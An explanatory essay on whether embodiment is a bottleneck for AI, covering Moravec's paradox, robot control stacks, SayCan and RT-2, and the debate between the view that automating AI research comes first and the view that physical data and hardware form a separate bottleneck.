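# Is Embodiment a Bottleneck for AI? The Order of Cognitive and Physical Capabilities

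## What embodiment means here and how robots are controlled

Embodiment means having a body, with sensors for perceiving the physical world and actuators, such as motors and grippers, for changing it. A warehouse robot is embodied, while a chatbot is not. The software engineer and blogger Newman (2026) observes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all of the visible recent progress in AI is in knowledge work, which can be done inside a computer, without a body.

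As a result, AI's abilities are uneven. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), leading models controlling a simulated humanoid got only five dishes to the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Physical robots also struggle with difficult tasks. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best general-purpose model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. (General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable, are large models trained mainly on text, images and code for many uses.) These figures may not last, since Playground also measured far faster improvement in the three months to November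 2026 than in the year before. The dispute is over whether general AI progress or separate work on robots will close the gap.

### Two questions under one word

People use "embodiment" in arguments about two different questions. The first is whether a system can understand and reason as people do without a body or any experience of handling things. The second is whether physical work requires more than intelligence, such as recordings of robot movement, better hands, or many hours of trials on real hardware.

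These questions can have different answers. Someone may believe that a model with no body can become a superb mathematician, yet expect it to be useless at plumbing until somebody collects the right data. Someone else may believe that intelligence requires a body but accept a simulated one, in which case good mechanical hands would matter little. If intelligence needs a body, the lack of one limits AI everywhere, including in mathematics. If only physical work needs something extra, progress is delayed in kitchens, factories and building sites, but not for AI that works entirely in a data center.

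Three positions recur in the debate. The cognition-first view is that AI should, or will, automate AI research before robotics, and that robotics then becomes tractable. The separate-bottleneck view is that physical capability needs data, hardware and real-world testing that greater intelligence does not supply. The embodied-intelligence view is that general intelligence itself depends on having, or having had, a body.

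### Moravec's paradox

Computers were better at thinking than at handling objects long before language models existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

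*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how robotics lagged behind computer reasoning. By 1965 computers ran programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry and solved calculus problems. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to such computers. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Two decades later Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the robotic machinery available for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

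Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organized for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly. They don't notice because, until computers arrived, they had nothing better to compare themselves with. People also rarely admire the skill of picking up a cup, because almost everyone has it.

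A skill's age alone cannot explain how hard it is for AI. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also old, yet computers communicate with each other far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds the condition that a skill must have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction for as long as it existed, so that selection kept improving it. Erdil also argues that evolution could tune the brain's layout and its methods of learning, but not the strength of each connection, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. On this account, a child learns to grasp things from little experience because the learning method is very good. An AI system without that method needs much more data, which exists for language but mostly not for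 movement.

Erdil used the argument to predict that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The predicted order has held in the two years since.

Treating the paradox as a law would still be a mistake. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. In the tasks that remain, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are negatively correlated almost by construction. Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. Narayanan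 also doubted that reasoning was easy for AI. That doubt now looks less justified, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

Moravec's own forecast is a further reason for caution. He expected robots to develop roughly as animals had. Machines with the competence of a reptile would arrive between 2000 and 2010 and do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and assembling meals. Learning would follow, then the ability to simulate a task before doing it, and human-like reasoning would come only in the 2030s. He had correctly described which problems were harder, but that did not help him predict which would be solved first. The paradox describes how AI had progressed up to the 1980s, and it includes no estimate of how long physical capabilities will take or whether very capable AI would shorten that time.

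### How a robot puts a cup on a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The classical way to control the arm is to divide the job into layers.

The first step is perception. Software picks out which pixels in the camera image belong to the cup (segmentation), works out how far away each visible point on the cup is, and combines the two to find the cup's position and orientation. It does the same for the shelf and anything in the way.

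Planning then breaks the task into steps: approach, grasp, lift, carry, lower, release, withdraw. It includes grasp planning, the choice of where the fingers should touch. A secure grip on the rim may still be wrong if the next shelf up leaves no room for the hand. The plan also has to change if the cup slips or a person reaches across.

Each step produces a target for the gripper. Three numbers give its position, three give its rotation, and one sets how far the fingers open.

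However, an arm has no motor that moves the gripper "up" or "left". Its motors move joints, so software must convert the gripper's target pose into joint angles. If *q* is the list of joint angles, the arm's geometry determines the gripper's pose, *x* = *f*(*q*), which is simple to calculate. The reverse problem, finding a *q* that produces the desired *x*, is called inverse kinematics. It has no solution if the target is out of reach. For a reachable target, an arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions, just as a person can keep a hand flat on a table while swinging the elbow. The software picks one that avoids collisions and stays within the joints' limits.

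The motor loop is the lowest level of control. Sensors measure each joint's angle, and a controller compares it with the intended angle and corrects the error. In a simple version, the turning force is *K*₁ × (intended angle − actual angle) − *K*₂ × (joint speed). The first term pulls the joint toward its target, and the second damps the movement so that the arm does not overshoot. The two constants depend on the arm.

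These layers run at very different speeds. A plan may need revision only every few seconds, or when something goes wrong. New gripper targets typically have to arrive several times a second for slow, careful placing, and tens of times a second when objects move or slip. The motor loop commonly runs hundreds of times a second or more, because when a hand bumps into a shelf, the force builds within milliseconds. A slow system can therefore do useful work in the upper layers while fast, simple controllers handle the lower ones. The journalist Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds to plan its next movement. Such pauses are tolerable when the robot is picking up a stationary cup, but too long for catching one that tips over.

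Someone also has to build the layers. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an experiment in which language models wrote programs to control robots. The models first had ready-made functions for tasks such as grasping. When the researchers removed those functions and left only the underlying steps of segmentation, depth processing, grasp planning and inverse kinematics, success rates dropped sharply.

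### How robots learn

In robotics, a policy is the rule or trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next action. An engineer can write one by hand, which works well in a factory where the same part arrives in the same place all day. For less predictable settings such as kitchens, most researchers now train the policy instead.

Imitation learning trains a policy on examples, usually collected through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely to perform a task. A computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and the policy learns to produce similar commands from similar images. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7* describes operators using virtual-reality headsets or "puppet" rigs, in which they move a small copy of the arm and the real arm mirrors it. ALOHA, a two-armed system from 2023, made such recording much cheaper.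 Still, each hour of demonstration takes about an hour of someone's work, and a policy trained this way can fail when a small error puts it in a situation that no demonstrator recorded.

Reinforcement learning trains the robot with a score instead of examples. The robot tries something, receives a reward if it succeeds, and training makes the successful actions more likely. This can take an enormous number of attempts, so researchers often run them in simulation, where nothing breaks and thousands of copies can practice at once. But friction, soft materials and camera noise are difficult to imitate exactly, so a policy that works in simulation can perform worse on real hardware. This loss in performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

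### From SayCan to RT-2

Language models were first used in robotics at the planning layer. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a Google system built to keep a language model from suggesting actions the robot can't perform. For example, a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one or can't use it.

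SayCan gave the model a fixed menu of trained skills such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge", and scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed, given the present scene)

The language model supplied the first number. The second came from a value function, an estimate of future reward that the team trained by reinforcement learning, largely in simulation. Because the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate amounts to a probability of success. If no sponge was in view, "pick up the sponge" scored low, however sensible it sounded, and "find a sponge" could be chosen instead. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, the system added it to the list of completed steps, and the scoring repeated until "done" scored highest. Separate policies controlled the robot's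 movements, and the team found that those trained by imitation succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, those rates were 81% and 60%, so the new room barely affected planning but hurt execution much more. The gap was widest in a trial with drawers, where SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly but the robot completed only a third of them. Replacing an earlier language model, FLAN, with the stronger PaLM raised the completion rate in the mock kitchen from 61% to 74%. But that gain came from choosing better steps, which can't make up for a skill the robot performs badly.

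A year later another Google team had a language model produce the movements itself. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term vision-language-action model, or VLA, for a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The team started with models already trained on images and text from the web, and trained them further on demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. They represented movements as text. Each action became eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, six for the gripper's change in position and rotation, and one for its opening, with every continuous quantity rounded to one of 256 values. The team kept web data in this second stage of training so that the model would not lose what it had learned earlier.

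In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, on familiar tasks. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. It could also follow instructions unlike any in the robot data, such as picking up the bag that was about to fall off the table.

Two of RT-2's limits bear on whether embodiment is a bottleneck. First, its web training taught it no motions beyond those in the demonstrations, though it could apply a familiar grasp to a new object for a new reason. Brohan and colleagues attributed this limit to a lack of variety in the recorded skills. Second, it was slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced one to three actions a second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five.

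Engineers can now place a general-purpose model at several points in the control stack. It can supervise a VLA, accepting or overriding its proposed movements. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found that it did worse than the VLA on its own, though the best supervisors came close and gave a net benefit on tasks the VLA could not do alone. Under code-as-policy, the language model writes a program that runs the robot. Under agent-as-policy, the model chooses each command from live observations, with no specialized robot model in between. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, compared this kind of direct control with a classical control stack on a two-armed robot. Even with direct control, Astra can specify where the gripper should go, but faster software still has to drive the motors.

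## The case for automating AI research first and robotics afterwards

The cognition-first view is that AI companies will automate AI research before robotics, and that they should, because this is also the quickest way to get skilled robots. Some people agree that companies will do this but dislike the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that companies intend to automate AI research first, which he called unfortunate.

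The argument has five premises:

1. AI research takes place almost entirely inside computers.
2. Researchers can check most of its results quickly.
3. A trained AI system can run as many copies at once, so automating AI research produces a huge number of capable researchers.
4. What holds robotics back is mainly a set of unsolved research problems.
5. Enough capable researchers will solve those problems, and much sooner than people would.

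If all five are true, the fastest route to a skilled robot starts in a data center.

Human bodies already do physical work, so the laws of physics don't rule out robots that can do it too. Kokotajlo adds that robotics has advanced at a decent pace over the past five to ten years with only people working on it, and he expects a million superintelligent researchers to make much faster progress.

The most persuasive argument for automating AI research first is that it could find better learning algorithms for robots. Erdil attributes a child's skill at grasping to an inborn learning method. That method is an algorithm, and researchers can look for algorithms without a robot. If automated researchers found one as good as a child's, robots would need far fewer demonstrations, and today's shortage of movement data would matter much less. Proponents of the cognition-first view can therefore agree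 that robots lack data and still think AI research is the best remedy.

### A rule for ordering hard problems

The idea of building the problem-solver first is about as old as AI. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in an essay published in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. DeepMind, a London laboratory that opened in 2010, had the similar mission of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

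Both rest on the general rule that researchers facing several hard problems should start with the one that gives fast feedback, has checkable results and offers the most leverage over the others. Fast feedback allows more attempts in a year. Checkable results show whether an attempt was an improvement and provide the score that reinforcement learning needs. AI research differs from a game such as chess in its leverage. Chess has quick feedback and a clear winner, but a better chess program helps with almost nothing else. Robotics has enormous economic value, but its feedback is slow because each real trial takes time and somebody often has to reset the scene.

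A simple calculation shows when the rule pays off. Suppose that people would need *A* years to automate AI research and *R* years to solve robotics, and that automated researchers would do robotics *s* times faster than people. Starting with robotics delivers robots after *R* years. Starting with AI research delivers them after *A* + *R*/*s* years, which is sooner only if

*A* < *R* × (1 − 1/*s*).

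If robotics would take people 20 years and automated researchers are ten times faster at it, automating AI research first is better as long as that takes less than 18 years. If they are only 1.25 times faster, the limit falls to four years. Companies don't face exactly this choice, because they can work on both at once. Still, the case for this order depends heavily on *s*, the speedup in robotics, and fast progress within AI research does not by itself make *s* large.

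### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe the order in more detail in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI, to begin before an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

People who expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones give three reasons. Cognitive tasks cover a narrower range than physical tasks, especially in AI research. Far more data exists on how people do them, including documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. And virtual tasks avoid the frictions of the physical world. An industrial explosion would also start more slowly than an intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies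 of a new AI system as soon as it finishes training, but even with a perfect humanoid design it would need years to build millions of robots.

These are good reasons to expect robots to come later, but they give less support to the claim that automated researchers would then solve robotics quickly. The expensive data and physical friction that delay robotics would remain after the number of researchers multiplied, and would limit how much the extra researchers could achieve.

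Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labor.** People still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch, advise them in real time and reorganize whole factories. Forethought estimates that output could rise about tenfold: roughly double from better individual work, triple from better-run firms, and double again from office workers moving into manual jobs.
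- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Human workers can only become so efficient, so demand shifts to machines that replace them. No single robot would need to copy itself. Instead, a set of factories would make the parts for the machines that make more parts, and together they could reproduce the whole system. Many of the machines would not look like people.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought's reasoning is that small things are quicker to build, as the rapid reproduction of bacteria suggests.

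The tenfold figure is optimistic because it assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, and a leading firm may owe some of its advantage to better equipment or a better location. Even if the number is too high, AI could plausibly still improve the average firm. This answers the objection that working on cognition first would leave AI unable to affect the physical world until robots are ready. A very capable AI could direct people in the meantime.

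This arrangement might also help with the data shortage. Millions of workers wearing cameras would record an enormous amount of skilled manual work, and some of those recordings could train robots. But the recordings would accumulate only as fast as people work, and only after companies had supplied the cameras and workers had agreed to wear them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when, if ever, AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this ability is nearly imminent. Lee, a journalist, believes AI might never have it.

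### Robots in AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario in which events happen in this order. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Robots play almost no part until then.

In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI plans the economy and governments waive most regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there for high pay, and the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building factories. Much of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario closely follows Forethought's path from AI-directed people to robot factories, and it recommends an account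 by Forethought with which it basically agrees.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects superintelligence to learn to control robots incredibly fast, since by definition it would need no more data than a person does. He considers producing the robots more of a bottleneck, and proposes converting car factories, because cars and robots use similar materials and components. American car plants switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and he guesses that superintelligent managers could make such a change about five times faster. He extrapolates that figure from the gap between ordinary managers and the best industrialists, which is weak evidence for a specific number, although the wartime precedent is real.

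His answer on control is weaker than it sounds. If superintelligence means a system that learns from as little data as a person, it would quickly learn to operate a robot, but that definition doesn't show that automated AI research will produce such a system. In the scenario, automated research produces one through a series of algorithmic discoveries.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on scenario co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, takes physical limits seriously. It separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. The AI 2027 team rejects the first kind as a reason to expect slow AI progress, because better researchers use computing power more efficiently. According to the post, algorithms account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020. This is evidence that research can make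 up for a shortage of chips, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for a shortage of robot trials.

The team's next scenario puts robots earlier in the sequence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), robot production takes off in the 2032 chapter, three years before AI matches top human experts in every field. The team presents the effects of the delay as predictions, so it seems to think that a robot boom can begin without superintelligence, provided that AI is already very capable and has more time to spread through the economy.

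### How well the premises hold up

AI research does happen mostly inside computers. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, the work is largely optimizing complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and much of it is software engineering. The main exception is hardware. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips as part of AI research and development, and somebody has to build the chips and data centers. AI 2027 takes this hardware limit into account. At one point OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times faster than people, but algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold because the copies lack enough computing power for experiments.

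Results in AI research can also be checked quickly, especially in engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a test by Anthropic, the company he co-founded, in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small language model as much as it can. The result is measured by running time, which leaves little room for dispute. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

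Research ideas are harder to score. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from engineering up through running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Clark replies that AI rarely needs brilliant ideas to advance, because most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He also judged that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, though that looks less certain now that AI systems have proved major theorems. Choosing a research direction is still different from proving a theorem, because no program can verify in advance that the choice is good.

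Copying a trained system is easy, and nobody disputes that a company could run a great many copies, but how much faster they would make progress is uncertain. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues held in July 2025, AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts could not agree on whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. Improvements might compound, or they might run into diminishing returns. People might remain essential for a few tasks that AI can't do, or progress might keep creating new tasks of that kind. Hyperdimensional offers a similarly wide range: automated researchers might make yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency ten times larger, or only a fifth larger.

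Robotics is partly a research problem. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The note concludes that the limit appears to be data. Research could reduce the amount of data robots need by finding a better learning algorithm, but recording people as they fold shirts or fit pipes to collect that data takes labor, and so does building the robots.

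The weakest premise is the last one, that enough researchers will solve robotics quickly. The argument depends heavily on it, because the first three premises could all be true and lead only to faster progress in AI research. Some workshop participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to achieve little in other fields without costly work to gather data and adapt it to each one.

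Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to two properties. Sample efficiency is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. Serial experimentation is the need to see the result of one trial before designing the next. Even a thousand researchers with enough robots to run a thousand different trials at once cannot run the tenth trial in a sequence before the ninth has finished. Hyperdimensional raises the objection about data, arguing that robots could perhaps learn all physical labor from enough recordings of human perception, but that AI researchers cannot automate the collection of those recordings.

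Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much this could matter. If *p* is the share of robotics work that automated researchers can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster they do that share, the overall speedup is

*s* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose half the work consists of waiting for robot trials, collecting data and building hardware, and this half can't be sped up. Then *s* stays below 2, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. In the earlier example, where people would need 20 years to solve robotics, starting with AI research would bring robots sooner only if automating that research took less than ten years. If only 5% of the work couldn't be sped up, *s* could approach 20.

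Supporters of the cognition-first view can answer that the share of research slowed by physical trials is not fixed. Better researchers might move trials into simulation, get more information from each one, or build laboratories that run experiments automatically. This is a fair reply, and it makes the case depend on specific questions about robots rather than a general argument about intelligence.

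In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a suitable machine. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so the AI would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. This would require neither superintelligence nor a separate effort to solve robotics. Binder also argues that existing hardware is good enough, partly because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades.

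If an AI could do every remote job, the conclusion would be hard to reject. But an AI can automate AI research without being able to do all those jobs. It would need to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, none of which requires reacting to a slipping cup within a fraction of a second. Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing all the work that people do. His argument supports the cognition-first view only if automated AI research leads to the much more general AI that could do every remote job, and if learning to handle the physical world is not one of the last steps in building it.

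## The case that physical skill is a separate bottleneck

People who hold the separate-bottleneck view can accept that AI will do most robotics research and do it well. They claim that intelligence and physical experiment are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful but neither can replace the other. For example, a better cook can bake better bread in the same oven, but ten times as many cooks can't bake ten times as many loaves in it. If robotics works this way, adding researchers helps a great deal at first, then less and less, until progress depends on how many physical trials they can run.

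### Testing a better researcher and testing a better robot

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that rapid progress in AI research need not carry over to robotics, because the feedback in robotics is physical and expensive. If an automated researcher proposes a better way to train AI researchers, a company can test it by giving the new system research problems in a data center. To test a better way to train robots, somebody eventually has to put the new policy on a robot. Failures can also do more damage in the physical world, since a wrong turn can wreck a car, while a wrong answer to a math problem wastes only a little computing time.

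Better simulators would reduce the number of real trials needed, and the magazine accepts that AI could help build these simulators. But it expects robots to fall short of people even with a perfect simulator and the best possible learning algorithm, because today's robot hands are weaker and far less sensitive than human ones. Someone therefore also has to invent better hardware.

A group funded by ARIA, a British research agency, is developing an electronic skin that senses force, strain and temperature. AI could suggest where to put the sensors, allowing for wiring, flexibility and cost. But the surest way to find out whether the skin survives a month of hard use is to test it for that long. Inference Magazine concludes that AI would shorten the cycle of designing, building and testing without eliminating it, and that making prototypes would then limit how fast hardware improves. This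 conclusion would be wrong if simulation became good enough to answer every question in hardware design.

A reader commenting on the essay made an argument much like Binder's. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well would hardly be the product of an intelligence explosion.

This is a good reply to half of the essay. It would remove most of the slow work of training and testing robot policies, if the AI had a person's feel for objects and could react in time. It would not make the robot's hands stronger or produce more robots. How much that matters depends on what people can already do with remote-controlled machines. The reader, who said they were not an expert, had the impression that these machines were much more capable, more affordable and easier to mass-produce than one would expect from the rest of the robot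 industry.

### Several requirements at once

Newman's catalog of reasons why robotics is hard, from September 2026, is useful here because a robot could meet one requirement and still fail the others. A general-purpose robot needs:

- hands that are flexible, sensitive, strong and durable all at once, and software that can use them to fold a shirt or tighten a bolt in a cramped space;
- vision that can find an object in a crowded scene, work out where to grasp it and see where it is safe to step;
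- the ability to plan a long task, and to change the plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen;
- context, such as where the supplies are, or whether a hitch in a nursing-home resident's stride is normal or a sign that they are about to stumble;
- a body with enough strength, endurance and electrical power, which also stays upright.

A smarter general-purpose model would help most with planning and context, and probably a good deal with vision. It could also help control the hands, which Newman thinks may be as difficult as building them. It would not make an existing robot stronger. Some requirements also conflict. A robot on wheels can carry more and is less likely to fall, but it can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

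Most jobs need several of these abilities together. If a job depends on six, and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. Making two of them perfect, say planning and context, raises that to just 66%. Newman advises viewers of robot videos to ask which abilities the robot demonstrated and which the scene may have been arranged to avoid.

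Still, a long list of unsolved problems doesn't show that each needs its own solution. Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, gives a counterexample in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. His team spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. A company such as Physical Intelligence can now cover a wide variety of tasks in months, including folding laundry and packing eggs, because language models and vision systems give its robots a head start.

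### Brooks on why video is not enough

But folding laundry is an easy test of dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's observation that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with hands that only open and close. It can check its grip by sight, and an error of one to three centimeters does no harm. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In a debate that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil predicts that AI will control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even if that happens, Brooks could still be right about dexterity, because folding laundry requires so little of it.

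Brooks ran a robotics laboratory at MIT, and his companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He was responding to the popular idea that learning from enormous amounts of data might transform robots' dexterity, as it had transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train robots on video of people doing everyday tasks.

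According to Brooks, the earlier successes all depended on a first stage that engineers had designed. In speech systems, engineers cut the microphone signal into short frames and split it into frequency bands before the model receives it, using methods from decades of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Image models receive pixels already arranged in a grid, and the network's structure lets it recognize a cat in any part of the picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. People learned long ago how to record speech, images and text and send them to others, but they have no comparable way to record and replay touch.

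Brooks illustrates what video leaves out with two recordings from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anesthetized, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can see the matches as well as before. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of rule. A robot's policy usually turns current sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

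Size creates another problem, which better learning cannot remove. Doubling every length of a walking robot multiplies its mass by eight, along with the energy it needs for the same movements. A small humanoid that seems harmless is therefore little evidence that a full-size one is safe. Better control could make falls rarer, but a heavy metal leg would still be dangerous in a fall. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from full-size humanoids while they walk.

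He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He bases this estimate on his rule that robot technologies need at least a decade of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they are cheap and reliable (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Because the rule summarizes how long human engineers have taken, we can't use it to estimate how long far more capable researchers would take, which is the point in dispute.

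Readers also raised some good objections to the essay. One recalled that skeptics had expected language to be impossible to learn without experience of the things words refer to, but text alone had turned out to be enough for a great deal. Brooks concedes in the essay that this success surprised him. Another reader suggested that other sensors might do the job of touch. Brooks replied that he had no argument against that and was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

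His claim is therefore narrower than his title suggests. Robots need data that hardly anyone is collecting, and somebody has to work out how to collect it. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, for instance, has attached a touch-sensing robot hand to a glove, so that a person's finger movements control the robot hand while a computer records what the hand touches. AI could help with this work, and might design a better glove, but people would still have to wear it and do the tasks.

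### How much faster the whole project could go

Amdahl's law, S = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*), shows how strongly the remaining physical work limits the gain. Suppose that thinking takes up 60% of a robotics project (*p* = 0.6), and AI does that part 100 times faster (*k* = 100). Then

S = 1/(0.4 + 0.6/100) ≈ 2.5.

If the project used to take 100 weeks, the 60 weeks of thinking shrink to about four days, but the 40 weeks of physical work remain. Making the AI faster or running more copies of it raises *k*, but even an infinite *k* would save only about four more days.

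Defenders of the cognition-first view do better to argue that the physical share of the work can shrink. If fewer, more informative experiments let researchers skip half of the physical work, *p* would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the project would run about 4.8 times faster. Simulating that half would have the same effect, because it would then run at computer speed. To make the whole project ten times faster, *p* would have to reach about 0.91, which would require eliminating or simulating more than three-quarters of the original physical work.

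Running trials in parallel works differently. It leaves *p* and *k* alone and speeds up the physical part by a factor of its own, *m*:

S = 1/((1 − *p*)/*m* + *p*/*k*).

With four sets of robots working at once, the 40 weeks become ten and the project runs more than nine times faster. A rich company could buy many more than four sets. But even four sets require four times as many robots, plus whatever is needed to maintain them and reset the scene after each trial. The extra researchers become useful because the company has also bought more physical equipment, as one would expect if researchers and equipment are complements. Extra robots also don't speed up trials that have to run one after another.

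### Physical limits on AI research itself

McGrew, who now heads Arda, a startup that automates factories, applies a similar argument to AI research. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) recounts in Ukrainian his interview on the podcast *No Priors*, in which he rejected a popular calculation that automating 50% of AI researchers' work would double the speed of progress, automating 90% would make it ten times faster, and automating 99% a hundred times. These figures follow from the formula if *k* is infinite, so that S = 1/(1 − *p*). McGrew objected that the calculation includes only the researchers' work. Experiments also need computers, and when he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, the limit was the supply of processors, their location and how the company had connected them, not the number of researchers.

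McGrew estimates that AI labs now use their chips at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making new discoveries. Fully automated researchers might raise this to 90%, which would make the same chips about 2.6 times as productive, a gain he compares to the advance from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would raise productivity by only another 10%. Progress would jump once and then slow until someone built more data centers. He says that even an AI that could design a structure to enclose a star would first need bulldozers to build a bulldozer factory, and then bulldozers from that factory to clear the site for a data center.

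The weak point in McGrew's argument is that it treats the optimum as fixed. If researchers find better algorithms, the same processors can produce more than the old 100%, and McGrew's figures don't show how far this could go. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, considers whether AI could rapidly become smarter through better algorithms, without new chips. They also discuss a problem that favors McGrew, which is that some of the most important advances, including the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, bring benefits only at large scale. Automated researchers with small experiments might therefore miss the next one. Davidson still thinks that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop this rapid improvement.

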